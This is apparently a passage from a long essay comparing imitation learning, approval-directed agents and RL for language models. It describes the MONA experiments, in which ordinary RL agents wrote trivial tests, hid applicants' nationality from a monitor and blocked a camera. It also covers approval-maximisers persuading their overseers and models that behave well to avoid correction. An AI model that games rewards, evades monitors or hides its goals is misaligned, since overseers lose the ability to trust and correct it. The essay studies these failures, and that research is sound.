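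They also describe a way to beat every source without lowering the temperature. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 30% in the other's. On an even mix of questions, each scores 60%. If each writes 90% of the text in their own field, a model that reproduces the pooled text exactly will be right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 84% of the time. The earlier proof doesn't apply, because the two sources aren't equally represented on every question.

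### Is "no better than the demonstrator" a usable test?

Whether a low-temperature clone still imitates the commuter depends on the definition of imitation. A clone that always takes A agrees with her on 80% of mornings, while one that samples from her exact proportions agrees on only 68%. So if imitation means picking the action she would pick, the clone that outperforms her is also the better imitator. On the matching definition, a defender of the test has some grounds to say that this clone has stopped imitating, since she sometimes takes B and it never does. But that defence doesn't cover the model in the lawyer and cryptographer example, which matches its data exactly and still outperforms both of them.

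Scoring below the demonstrator also doesn't show that a system is imitating. T-REX scored zero on Hero, far below its demonstrator, but it was still trying to maximise a reward. An imitator can also outperform its demonstrator through luck or the choice of score. In the D-REX study, GAIL averaged 2,700 on a hopping task where the best demonstration scored 1,168, although GAIL only tries to match the demonstrations. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis note that a network can copy a slow algorithm's decisions and run much faster, so it outperforms its demonstrator on time even if it never makes a better decision.

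So imitation can't be defined as doing no better than the demonstrator, though that is often a fair prediction for a clone of one consistent person. It is more informative to ask what would happen if the learner became more capable. In the LessWrong thread, one commenter argued that a more capable imitator should only get better at imitating the same human, whereas a more capable human would get better at achieving her own goals. Zhang and colleagues likewise say that removing errors gives no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert. Abreu and colleagues complicate this a little, because a model may combine facts from different writers into an answer that none of them knew. Still, further training on the same games would make a ChessFormer better at predicting its players, but wouldn't reward it for finding a strong move that none of them would consider. Reinforcement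 learning does reward an agent for such discoveries, as the trick in Q*bert showed.

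## Are approval-directed agents imitation learners?

An approval-directed agent predicts how a human would judge an action, much as a behavioural clone predicts what a human would do. It then looks for the action that scores highest, as an RL agent does. Shah thought such an agent was very similar to an imitation learner, and Dai concluded that it could count as one.

### Hugh and Arthur

*Approval directed agents* (Christiano, 2014) illustrates the design with a human, Hugh, who oversees a machine, Arthur. Arthur estimates how Hugh would rate each action if he considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating.

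Arthur can't do better than the less able of the two, since an action has to look good to both. In chess, Arthur plays the moves Hugh would think are good, even if there is a better move whose point Hugh would miss.

Christiano sketches several ways for Arthur to learn what Hugh approves of. In one, Arthur keeps a statistical model of its own observations and of Hugh's approval of each possible action at each moment. Hugh can rate any action at any time, including actions Arthur didn't take, and Arthur updates the model.

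The commuter can take Hugh's place. After the bridge opens, she spends an evening thinking about the three roads and rates A at 6, B at 5 and C at 9. An agent that predicts these ratings correctly takes C every morning, even though she has never crossed the bridge. Her ratings can also convey information that her driving record couldn't. For example, she can rate B highest on the dates when she has to take her son to school.

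### Why not infer her goals, or copy her?

Many researchers objected that goals are easier to learn than good decisions. Christiano answered them in *Learn policies or goals?*, which lists three versions of the objection. The first is that a goal combined with a model of the world is often the simplest description of a policy. The second is that evidence about human goals is plentiful, while ratings of individual decisions are expensive. The third is that the overseer's judgement limits how good an approval-directed agent's decisions can be.

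To answer the first two complaints, Christiano asks the reader to imagine trying to win the approval of an alien overseer. A sensible plan would be to watch the aliens, run IRL on their behaviour and then help them get what they seem to want. Because the agent could learn which outcomes the aliens desire by watching them, it would need only enough ratings to confirm a few hypotheses, such as that the overseer approves of actions that lead to those outcomes. Christiano answers the third complaint by having a second approval-directed agent help the overseer, so that together they are capable enough to evaluate the first agent's actions.

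An agent that followed the alien plan would learn mostly from demonstrations, so the demonstration-based definition could include it. The definition would exclude an agent that learned only from ratings, even though both agents choose actions by the same rule.

Unlike an IRL agent, an approval-directed agent can treat the inferred reward as an approximation and depart from it. Even if IRL inferred that the commuter cared only about travel time, an approval-directed agent would take B on a school day if it predicted that she would object to leaving her son behind.

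In another post, on how to reward an agent for behaving well, Christiano treats evaluation by an overseer, imitation and IRL as three separate approaches. He illustrates a problem with imitation using an overseer who builds a tower of blocks. The overseer stacks them quickly, and the tower stays up 99% of the time. The agent is clumsier, and its tower falls whenever it works quickly. It should stack slowly, but the overseer never does, so an imitator has no slow demonstrations to copy. It will probably hurry and fail, because that at least matches the 1% of demonstrations in which the tower falls. An overseer who rates the results can give a higher score to a tower that is built slowly and stays up.

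Dai later found an old comment in which Christiano gave this kind of difficulty as the only reason to prefer approval-directed agents to straightforward imitators. Christiano's point was that copying how somebody does a task can be more difficult than getting the task done by another method entirely. This counts against calling approval-directed agents imitators under the matching definition, since the design is most useful when the agent shouldn't act as the human does. The slow builder matches the overseer only if the designer measures whether the tower stands and ignores how long it took to build.

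Ratings can also fail. An agent that has to draw an original picture might copy an existing one with small changes, and the overseer might have to compare the drawing with every existing picture to detect this. Christiano points out that an adversarial imitator such as GAIL could also copy without being detected. An overseer can at least ask to see how the agent produced the picture, but GAIL's second network can't have that information, because it would reveal whether the picture came from the agent or the human.

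### When the two policies coincide

Shah suggested thinking of approval-direction as "imitation of a particular weird kind of human", one who deliberates for a while before choosing any action. To see how far this works, let r(s, a) be the rating that the human would give action a in state s after thinking at length, and let A(s) be the set of available actions. The approval-directed policy is

π_V(a | s) = 1 for the a in A(s) with the highest E[r(s, a)], and 0 for every other a

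where E averages over whatever the agent doesn't know about the rating. The policy of an imitator that copies the deliberating human perfectly is

π_D(a | s) = P(the human does a in s, after thinking at length)

Since π_V puts all its probability on one action, the policies can agree only if the deliberating human always takes that action. Let D(s) be the set of actions that she thinks about, and suppose that she takes the one in D(s) that she rates highest. If the agent knows her ratings and there are no ties, then

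π_V = π_D in state s exactly when the top-rated action in A(s) is also in D(s)

If D(s) leaves out an action, that action might be the one she would have rated highest. So the policies are guaranteed to match, whatever her ratings, only if she considers every available action and chooses the one she rates highest.

With ratings of 6, 5 and 9 for roads A, B and C, a commuter who considers all three and takes the one she rates highest takes C, and so does her imitator. If she hasn't heard about the bridge, she considers only A and B and takes A, however long she thinks, and the imitator does the same. The approval-directed agent takes C, because it predicts how she would rate C if somebody suggested it. The policies also differ if she considers all three roads but chooses randomly, with probabilities proportional to exp(rating). She takes C on 93.6% of mornings, A on 4.7% and B on 1.7%. The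 imitator reproduces those percentages, while the approval-directed agent takes C every time.

The condition is easy to meet with only three roads to choose from, but unrealistic in most other tasks. For example, a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰ strings of ten words, which is too many for anyone to consider before answering a question.

Uncertainty can separate the policies even when the overseer considers everything. In an example from *Approval directed agents*, Arthur has to decide whether to drive across a bridge. It thinks that the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and that Hugh knows for certain whether it will hold. Suppose Hugh gives the best action a rating of 1 and everything else 0. The expected rating of an action is then the probability that Hugh would choose it, which is 0.99 for crossing and 0.01 for a detour. Arthur therefore crosses, and a clone of the deliberating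 Hugh would too if it always output its most probable action.

Christiano thinks this is the wrong way for Hugh to rate. Suppose Hugh instead gives 1 to a safe crossing, 0 to a crossing that ends in the river and 0.995 to a detour. Crossing now has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur takes the detour. This is the more sensible decision for someone who doesn't know what Hugh knows, even though Hugh, being well informed, would have crossed 99 times out of 100.

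The example also shows that a human can turn an approval-directed agent into an imitator by approving only of what she would have done herself. If she always makes the same choice in the same state, the agent copies her exactly. So imitation of a consistent human can be a special case of approval-direction, which is the reverse of what Dai proposed.

Shah's description can still be made to fit every case by imagining a human who considers everything and knows only what the agent knows. But if demonstrators can be imaginary, every agent counts as an imitation learner. An ordinary RL agent, for example, would be imitating an imaginary person who maximises the same reward.

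### Does the case for IRL carry over?

Dai argued that approval-directed agents count as imitation learners because the category already includes IRL, which can also find actions the human wouldn't have thought of. He acknowledged that none of the usual imitation learning techniques exactly matched an approval-directed agent.

People count IRL as imitation because it learns from demonstrations or because, as Ho and Ermon proved, one form of it reproduces the demonstrator's behaviour, not because it can find new actions. IRL is least like imitation when it does something the demonstrator never considered, so the fact that approval-directed agents can also find new actions is no reason to count them as imitation learners. Ho and Ermon's proof also has no counterpart for approval-directed agents, because such an agent loses nothing by behaving differently from Hugh if he approves.

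A better argument for including approval-directed agents is that giving a rating is also something Hugh does, so a system that learns from his recorded ratings to predict his next one is doing behavioural cloning, with the rating as the action. RL from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots, likewise uses a model that predicts people's judgements. The 2026 post *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* describes the evaluator inside an approval-directed agent as a "learned imitation" of the human supervisor.

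But the agent then searches for whichever action this imitation scores highest, and Hugh never demonstrated that search. Similarly, learning to imitate a film critic's reviews doesn't involve imitating anyone making the film that the critic would most admire. The agent therefore has an imitator as one of its parts, but it is not itself an imitation learner, at least if the term describes how the whole system chooses its actions.

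An evaluator that imitates a human also has that human's limits. The same post describes a hypothetical AI that is trying to invent futuristic nanotechnology and considers exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances". The supervisor doesn't know what the phrase means, so a faithful copy can't evaluate the plan. Christiano would answer by giving the supervisor AI assistants, as in his reply about overseers who are less capable than their agents. The post expresses doubt that this would work.

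### What maximising does to errors

Dai did think approval-direction looked "a lot riskier" than the narrower kinds of imitation learning, because the agent optimises over an estimate of human approval. A search for high scores might find actions that Hugh wrongly approves of, or actions that the agent wrongly expects him to approve of.

A simple calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that 1,000 actions all deserve a rating of 6, and that the agent's score for each is 6 plus an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one point. The average size of the largest error is

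E[ max(ε₁, ε₂, …, ε₁₀₀₀) ] ≈ 3.2

About one error in 1,450 exceeds 3.2 points, so the largest of 1,000 errors tends to be about that size. The agent therefore picks an action that it scores at about 9.2 but that is worth 6. If an imitator picks one of the 1,000 actions at random, without using the scores, the average error is zero. The agent's top score would be about 0.85 points too high with three actions to choose from, and almost 4.9 points too high with a million.

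This overrating does no damage when every action is equally good, but it can lead the agent to choose a much worse action when they differ. If one extra action deserves a 9, the agent will choose one of the 1,000 sixes instead about six times in ten. The problem is worse if the agent is less accurate about strange actions. If we add 1,000 strange actions that deserve only a 5, with errors twice as large, the highest score among them will be about 11.5, so the agent will nearly always choose a strange action over an ordinary one. Real errors are rarely independent or exactly normal, so these figures illustrate the mechanism and don't estimate the danger in any real system.

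Shah asked whether imitation had the same weakness. An imitator might copy safety problems in what Hugh does, just as an approval-directed agent might inherit problems in what he approves of, and it might mispredict his actions just as the agent might mispredict his approval. Dai replied that a human mind doesn't search hard enough to leave the range in which its approval is reliable, perhaps because it has a "proposal generator" that suggests only fairly ordinary actions. A system that predicts what a human would do is also less likely to end up where its predictions fail.

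The coincidence condition shows when each of them is right. The two policies are certain to coincide when the human really does consider all 1,000 actions and choose by her own flawed ratings. She would then overrate her choice by 3.2 points too, and a perfect imitator would inherit the mistake. But people usually compare a handful of options. If she thinks of three, she will overrate her choice by much less, and an imitator that samples from her choices doesn't search for the worst errors in its predictions. Dai's argument is therefore stronger for imitators of ordinary humans. Such imitators can still be unreliable, since the clone that guessed at Y produced nonsense nearly half the time.

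In a more dramatic version of the worry, one reader of Christiano's essay imagined giving a simulated Hugh a detailed description of every option and a dial for his approval, and predicted that the search would find a sequence of actions whose description brainwashed Hugh into approving. Another reader replied that this happens only if the agent searches over whole sequences, and that the harm would come from describing the sequence to Hugh, not from carrying it out. A search over single actions would look for single actions that won him over. The same reader conceded that a long enough search will find actions that Hugh misjudges, and said that Hugh should ideally be smarter than the process that proposes them.

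Christiano's own remedy was to make Arthur's internal steps approval-directed too. Arthur would perform a calculation only if Hugh would approve of performing it, so it wouldn't look for flaws in Hugh's ratings. A commenter couldn't see how this did more than move the errors one level down. Rice's *Possibility of act-based agents* collects similar doubts, including the complaint that maximising approval still means taking whichever action "argmaxes some score". An agent that avoids maximising because Hugh disapproves of it must choose by some other rule, which, according to the complaint, nobody has written down.

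### A tested relative

In the thread, Shah first thought of myopia as a possible safety-relevant difference. A myopic agent chooses each action without regard to the rewards it might collect later. He then decided that an imitator could be myopic in the same way. Six years later he was the senior author of an experiment on myopic agents at Google DeepMind. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, trained agents to choose the action a that maximises

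r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In an interview with AXRP (2025), co-author David Lindner said that r_I mostly evaluates outcomes, so it is often zero for intermediate steps, while r_A evaluates an intermediate action's long-term effect. If r_I is zero and r_A is the rating Hugh would give on reflection, MONA's rule is the same as Arthur's. Farquhar and colleagues cite Christiano's 2014 essay as describing a similar target.

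MONA is meant to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent gets a high reward through a strategy its designers wouldn't want, and at least two of the strategy's steps raise the reward only in combination. Ordinary RL can teach an agent the early steps because they lead to reward later. MONA doesn't pass later rewards back to earlier steps, so a step that sets up a hack is rewarded only if the overseer thinks it is a good idea.

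Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three environments. The first two used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the third was a small grid.

| Task | What ordinary RL learned | What MONA learned |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a programming problem, then a program that passes them | To repeat one trivial test and write a program that passes it | To write more varied tests and better programs |
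| Rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the rewritten version | To hide the nationality in the tone of the summary | To decide without using nationality |
| Push one box into a hole while a camera watches | To block the camera with one box, then push both in | To push in one box |

In the programming task, the agent earned one reward for writing valid and correct tests and another for writing a program that passed them. When asked to sort a list, the ordinary RL agent wrote ten tests that all used the same already sorted list, then wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. MONA used the same rewards and scored lower on them, but its programs did better on tests the agent never saw.

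In the loan data, nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The MONA agent averaged about 0.4. The ordinary RL agent averaged more, even though a monitor penalised any mention of nationality and almost never found one. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, the ordinary RL agent's score fell sharply and the MONA agent's hardly changed.

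The researchers built these environments to make hacking possible, and they told the model it was a "bad programmer" so that training had something to improve. In a fourth environment, a series of auctions, they expected ordinary RL agents to learn to collude, but the agents never settled into doing so and the test was inconclusive. The three successes show that the mechanism works where the hack needs two or more steps, but not how often such hacks would arise in ordinary use. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems.

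MONA does not remove the overrating problem either. The agent still has an incentive to choose a single action that makes the overseer think well of it, and in the programming task it could still write a program that just lists the expected answers.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA earns at least as much reward as an expert when r_A is the total reward that would follow, on average, if that expert took over after the agent's next action. A perfect imitator would only equal the expert. They describe imitation as a "0-step" improvement on the expert and MONA as a one-step improvement.

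The commuter example shows what one step means. Suppose that, before the bridge opens, a turning halfway along B would cut that journey to 12 minutes, but she never uses it. At her front door, the agent compares how long the trip would take if it chose the road and she drove from there, which is 20 minutes on A and 30 on B. It takes A every morning and beats her average of 22 minutes. But it never reaches the turning, because B is faster only for someone who already plans to turn off it. Ordinary RL could find the 12-minute route, and it could find a two-step hack in the same way.

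Whether the proof applies depends on how r_A is calculated. One obvious way is to let another agent finish the task and record the reward. Farquhar and colleagues tried something close to this in the loan task, using a frozen copy of the model to make the decision, and the hacking came back. The agent learned to write summaries whose tone swayed the frozen model. They conclude that approval has to depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on what happens when somebody carries it out.

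How the overseer forms her approval also determines how close MONA comes to imitation. In the most cautious version that Farquhar and colleagues describe, she predicts how she would finish the task herself and approves of an action only if it would help her do so. At the other extreme, she lets the agent finish the task in the real environment and calculates her approval from the final reward, which makes MONA equivalent to ordinary RL. Farquhar and colleagues expect that the best choice will often be close to the cautious end, with the overseer predicting how useful an action will be if the agent carries on from there. She then has to understand why the action would help, but she doesn't have to be able to finish the plan herself, so the agent can learn to do things that she couldn't demonstrate.

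## Where do the training methods of language models fall?

A large language model is trained in several stages. Some are imitation learning on every definition, and others are hard to fit into any. In imitation learning terms, the model is a policy, the state is the text so far, and an action is the choice of the next *token* (a word or part of a word). The environment only adds that token to the text.

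### Stage by stage

*Pretraining* comes first. From a huge collection of text, the model learns to make each recorded token as probable as possible:

maximise Σ ln π(xᵢ | x₀, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Pretraining uses the same calculation that gave the commuter's clone its 80/20 split, but with a vast number of writers in place of one driver. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) calls pretraining imitation learning and treats its objective as equivalent to behavioral cloning. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) keeps the objective but uses a smaller set of prompts with good responses, which may come from people or another model.

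In *RL from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses. A reward model learns to predict which response they prefer, and RL then trains the language model to score well on the reward model. Of the training stages, this is the closest to an approval-directed agent, although the raters rarely reflect at length.

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) uses the same comparisons without a separate reward model or any RL. An experiment in *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, suggests that DPO should not be classed as BC, although *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as working in a "supervised learning-like fashion". Further SFT on the preferred responses alone lowered the model's scores on every evaluation, while DPO on the same responses, paired with the rejected ones, raised them. The preferred responses were poor demonstrations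 for that model, even though comparing them with the rejected ones was useful.

The last kind of training is RL on answers that a program can check. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) gives the examples of checking whether a mathematical answer is equivalent to the correct one and whether code passes its tests. An answer key is a kind of record, but it doesn't show anyone working out the answer. The matching definition could be stretched to cover this training by making the final answer the only feature to match, just as every policy that got to the office matched the commuter in the earlier example.

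| Stage | What the model learns from | What training optimises | Closest relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Existing text | Probability of the recorded token | BC |
| SFT | Example responses | Probability of the recorded token | BC |
| RLHF | Comparisons between responses | Predicted preference, usually with a penalty for moving away from an earlier model | Approval-directed agent |
| DPO | Comparisons between responses | Probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one | RLHF |
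| RL on checkable answers | Tests or answer keys | How often the response passes | Ordinary RL |

Developers combine these stages in different orders. The Olmo 3 reasoning models went through SFT, DPO and then RL on checkable answers. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) trained a separate expert for each domain, using SFT and then RL, and finally trained a single model to imitate the experts. *Limite 1B* (2026), which trained a much smaller model, went back to SFT after its second RL run brought little improvement and became unstable, and then did a third RL run. So the last stage of training is a poor guide to whether a model is an imitator. DeepSeek-V4's last stage is imitation, but RL had already changed the experts it imitates.

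### Fine-tuning on demonstrations as IRL

SFT starts with demonstrations, so a designer could use IRL on them instead of BC. Wulfmeier and colleagues tried this with a method called IQLearn, which they rewrote so that its connection to BC is visible. It minimises the average, over the demonstrated tokens, of

λ( v(s) + ln π(a | s) − γv(s′) )² − ln π(a | s)

The second term is BC's usual objective, and with λ = 0 it is the only one. In the first term, v(s) is the value of the text so far, and v(s′) is its value after the next token. The method calculates both from the scores the model gives to possible tokens before turning them into probabilities. Adding the same number to every score in a state leaves the probabilities unchanged, so BC does not determine that number. The squared term determines it by linking each state's value to the next one's, so training on a token also depends on the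 value of the state it leads to. The expression inside the brackets is also, up to scale, the reward the model implicitly gives the token.

Wulfmeier and colleagues compared the methods on summarising, school mathematics and translation, using models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters in the main series. IQLearn usually scored as well as BC or better, and its responses were more varied. On English-to-German translation, it beat BC at all seven values of λ above zero that they tried. The value that did best on the development data gave a test score of 34.63 BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, compared with 32.34 for BC.

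They also checked whether the implicit rewards meant anything, by ranking the model's own outputs by total reward and comparing the ranking with the task's usual score:

| Task | Rank correlation, IQLearn | Rank correlation, BC |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising | 0.64 | −0.05 |
| Translation | 0.43 | −0.05 |
| School mathematics | 0.17 | −0.02 |

These rewards came from a version of IQLearn that also trained on some of the model's own outputs. Wulfmeier and colleagues suggest that the mathematics figure is low because the score depends only on the final number, so the rewards for most of the text correspond to nothing in the score.

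GAIL was harder to use. When its second network gave negative rewards, the model could learn to end its response immediately, and when the rewards were positive, it often wrote until it reached the length limit. Adding BC's objective helped. IQLearn avoids this problem because it can train on the demonstrations alone. For the smallest model, an IQLearn training step took 196 milliseconds, compared with 189 for BC.

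Practice was also less useful for an ordinary language model than it is for a driver, because the model can't delete a token, although it can write a correction afterwards. In a toy problem, the version of IQLearn that practised succeeded over 11% more often than the version that didn't when the learner could go back after a mistake, but there was no clear difference between them when it couldn't.

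Anyone who counts BC but not IRL as imitation has to say how large λ must be before a method stops being imitation, and the formula has no natural cutoff.

### When learning a reward first helps

Like IRL, RLHF raises the question of why one should learn a reward first instead of training the policy directly on the human data. In RLHF, the reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it learned from, and the responses that the language model generates during RL add no new human judgements.

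Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that RLHF, which first trains a reward model, produces the same policy as direct training on the comparisons under ideal conditions, where the reward models and policies under consideration correspond one to one and training finds the optimum. They prove a similar result for demonstrations. One version of SPIN trains a model to prefer the demonstrator's responses to its own, and on average this changes the model in exactly the same way as SFT.

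Using a separate reward model helped in practice. Swamy and colleagues compared two methods of training a model to summarise posts, with the same starting model, human comparisons and optimiser. The first applied DPO directly to the human comparisons. In the second, the model generated 25 summaries for each prompt, a reward model trained on the comparisons ranked them, and DPO trained the model on the best and worst. With GPT-4o as the judge, the second method won by about 10 to 12 percentage points, regardless of how much of the human data they used.

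They tested several explanations. Nearly tripling the number of prompts made almost no difference, which counts against the idea that extra samples simply make the optimisation easier. The explanation they did not rule out is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. Learning the reward first finds a simple rule for judging summaries, and RL then only has to consider policies that score well under simple rules. They compare this to a maze, where a few examples of routes that reach the exit being preferred to other routes are enough to learn what counts as success, but learning the policy directly requires data about which way to turn in every square.

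If this explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tried two such cases. With two-word summaries, the gain fell to about one percentage point. There was no gain when the score counted words shared with a particular reference summary, which a judge would have to know and could therefore simply write out. Predicting that an advantage will vanish is a fairly demanding test of the explanation, but all of these experiments concern summarising, so they don't establish it in general.

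Swamy and colleagues say their explanation descends from Ng and Russell's argument for IRL. The explanation also fits the example of the commuter's front door, where there was nothing to plan and learning a reward first made no difference.

### One scale from imitation to reward

RL on a language model usually starts from an imitator, and a penalty discourages the model from moving too far away from it. If π₀ is the *base policy* (the model before RL), the objective is to maximise

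J(π) = Σ π(a) r(a) − β D_KL(π‖π₀)

Here a is a whole response, r(a) is its reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty. This β has the opposite effect from the multiplier that sharpened the commuter's inferred reward, because a larger β keeps the learner closer to its starting behavior.

The best policy has a simple form. Writing out the divergence and moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

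J(π) = −β Σ π(a) ln( π(a) / [ π₀(a) exp(r(a)/β) ] )

The expression in square brackets would be a policy if its values added up to 1. Let Z be their sum, and let

π*(a) = π₀(a) exp(r(a)/β) / Z

Then J(π) = β ln Z − β D_KL(π‖π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is zero when π = π* and positive otherwise. So the optimum is π*, the base policy multiplied by exp(reward/β) and rescaled. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for an agent's whole trajectories.

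If the base policy is the commuter's clone, which chooses A 80% of the time and B 20%, and B earns one extra point of reward, the odds of B against A become exp(1/β) to 4. B's share approaches 20% as β grows without limit. It is 40% when β is 1 and 93% when β is 0.25, and it approaches 100% as β approaches zero. Imitation and reward maximisation are therefore the two extremes of a range, and β sets where the learner falls between them. If the base policy is an even split instead, the formula gives the soft policy of maximum-entropy IRL.

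An action with a base probability of zero stays at zero whatever its reward, because zero times anything is zero. But a high enough reward can make a very unlikely action likely. If the clone gives route C a probability of one in a million, and C earns four points more than the other routes, then at β = 0.25 the learner takes C about 90% of the time.

Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the base policy as the prior and the reward as evidence. They point out that without the penalty, RL would collapse the model onto whatever scores highest. They conclude that RL is the wrong framework for this kind of fine-tuning. The learner matches a target distribution, π*, but nobody has ever behaved according to π*, so this counts as imitation only if imitation doesn't require a real demonstrator.

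DPO uses the same formula backwards. Solving it for the reward gives r(a) = β ln( π*(a)/π₀(a) ) + β ln Z, and Z cancels when two responses to one prompt are compared. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) uses this to train the policy on comparisons directly. Writing c for the preferred response and d for the rejected one, training raises

β ln( π(c)/π₀(c) ) − β ln( π(d)/π₀(d) )

For the commuter's learner at β = 1, with B as c and A as d, this is ln(0.405/0.2) − ln(0.595/0.8) = 1, which recovers the extra point that B earned. DPO isn't cloning because its objective depends on this difference, so a model can improve on it by making the rejected response less likely without making the preferred one more likely. That change would not improve BC's objective.

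Some current methods do not keep the learner close to a fixed imitator. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that in GRPO, the RL algorithm used for DeepSeek-V4's experts, designers may measure the penalty from the SFT model or from the current policy. In the second case, the reference point changes as the learner does. Four rounds at β = 1, each starting from the last round's optimum, raise B from 20% to 93%, the same as one round at β = 0.25. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) sets the penalty to zero in an RL run on fairly small models. Such a model still starts as an imitator, but no term in its objective keeps it close to one.

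### Staying close to an imitator

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that the penalty fails as a safety measure when the base policy is a good Bayesian imitator, meaning one that weighs every explanation of the human's behaviour by how plausible it is. In that case, they argue, a learner can stay as close to the model of human behaviour as the penalty requires and still do something very inhuman.

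One difficulty is that a learner can be close to an imitator without being close to the person imitated. Suppose the commuter would never use the bridge, but her imitator, which has no data about bridges, gives it a probability of 1%. A learner that copies the imitator exactly has zero KL divergence from the imitator but infinite KL divergence from the commuter.

RL can exploit that 1% much further. Suppose the imitator assigns a 1% probability to the hypothesis that she always crosses the bridge once it opens. When the learner crosses on the first morning, the imitator counts the crossing as her behaviour and raises the probability of that hypothesis. After a few mornings it assigns a high probability to further crossings. The total divergence from crossing every morning is at most ln 100, or about 4.6 *nats* (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms), whether the commute continues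 for a week or for thirty years. If the imitator instead gave crossing an independent 1% probability each day, the divergence would grow by 4.6 nats every morning.

The proof applies this to an idealised imitator that considers every computable hypothesis and gives a program of length L bits a prior weight of 2⁻ᴸ.

1. Take any program that predicts the human's behaviour, and choose an event that has never happened, such as the bridge opening.

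2. Write a second program that behaves like the first until the event happens and then maximises the reward. The extra code has to describe the event, the reward, a target for how well to do and a search for a policy that does it. Let Δ be its length in bits.

3. The two programs have made identical predictions so far, so no data can favour one over the other. The second keeps at least 2^−Δ of the first one's weight.

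4. The same is true of every program. So when the event happens, the imitator gives a probability of at least 2^−Δ to the human becoming a reward maximiser, and a learner that does exactly this has a divergence of at most Δ bits over its whole future.

The learner is therefore penalised little for simple behaviour, even if no human would ever behave that way. More data helps very slowly. A simple event is no longer new once the data includes it, but other new events always remain, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred eventually grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They also found that measuring closeness by total variation is worse, because even with a perfect copy of the human as the base, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the reward.

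Real language models aren't ideal Bayesian imitators, so an experiment tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open model that had only been pretrained. One copy of Mixtral played a student. The RL agent played a teacher and received a reward from 0 to 1 for how positive each of the student's replies sounded. The agent's total divergence from Mixtral was limited to 10 or 20 nats for a conversation of 256 tokens.

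With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counts as neutral, which scores 0.5. The agent also switched from double to single spacing, which left room for more replies. It used most of its budget early, and after that Mixtral itself predicted more silence. With 10 nats, the agent went silent less reliably. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it rated the original Mixtral's teaching above the 20-nat agent's 88.7% of the time and above the 10-nat agent's 84.7% of the time.

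The researchers then doubled the length of the conversation without increasing the budget. If every odd reply used up some of the budget, silence should have become rarer. Silence was about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20, as expected from the argument that the agent uses the budget upfront.

They couldn't measure the agent's distance from real teachers. They infer that it exceeded 10 nats because e¹⁰ is about 22,000, and they doubt that even one in 22,000 recorded conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. That seems a reasonable guess. The experiment also leaves a step of the theory untested. Silence is a simple policy, but not because it maximises the reward, so the result doesn't show that reward-maximising policies in general are simple enough to incur only a small KL penalty. A teacher who doesn't answer is also much less serious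 than the catastrophes that motivate the paper.

Their alternative is to replace the imitator with the one that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda described in 2021, which keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the human and gives each action the *lowest* probability that any of them gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the human for help.

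For the commuter, let the plausible hypotheses be that she cares only about minutes, or that she also hates bridges. They give these predictions:

| | C | A | B | Ask her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only minutes matter | 76.2% | 19.0% | 4.8% | – |
| She hates bridges | 4.8% | 76.2% | 19.0% | – |
| Cautious imitator | 4.8% | 19.0% | 4.8% | 71.4% |

If the true hypothesis is in the set, the cautious imitator never gives a road a higher probability than she does. A learner's divergence from her is therefore no larger than its divergence from the imitator, so limiting its divergence from the imitator also limits its divergence from her and prevents it from taking any road she would never take. Cohen and colleagues describe the change as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

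The guarantee holds with high probability if the true hypothesis is among those the imitator started with. The requests for help also become rare, since the cubes of their probabilities have a finite sum. But nobody knows how to compute a usable approximation of this imitator, so Cohen and colleagues have not tested it experimentally. They suggest that a group of separately trained models might be a start, but hesitate to recommend one where a disaster is possible, because the group might omit the hypothesis that matters. They also accept that the method would limit a very capable system. If the best treatment for a disease involves steps that no human researcher might take, a learner under this constraint won't take them, even if a cure would earn a high reward.

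## Which claims about safety depend on the definition?

Most definitions of imitation learning classify a system by how its designers trained it. Safety claims are usually about what the trained system will do, and sometimes about what it is trying to achieve, neither of which follows directly from its training.

Suppose designers train a network to predict a chess player's moves and score it only on its predictions. Because the player wants to win, searching for winning moves is a good way to predict her, so the trained network may well contain such a search. Researchers call the score that training improves the *base objective*, and they call any goal the trained network itself has a *mesa-objective*. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes the worry behind these terms, that a capable model might develop an internal objective that differs from the base objective and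 then behave well to avoid correction. The prediction definition specifies the base objective but does not determine the mesa-objective.

### Whose goals does an imitator have?

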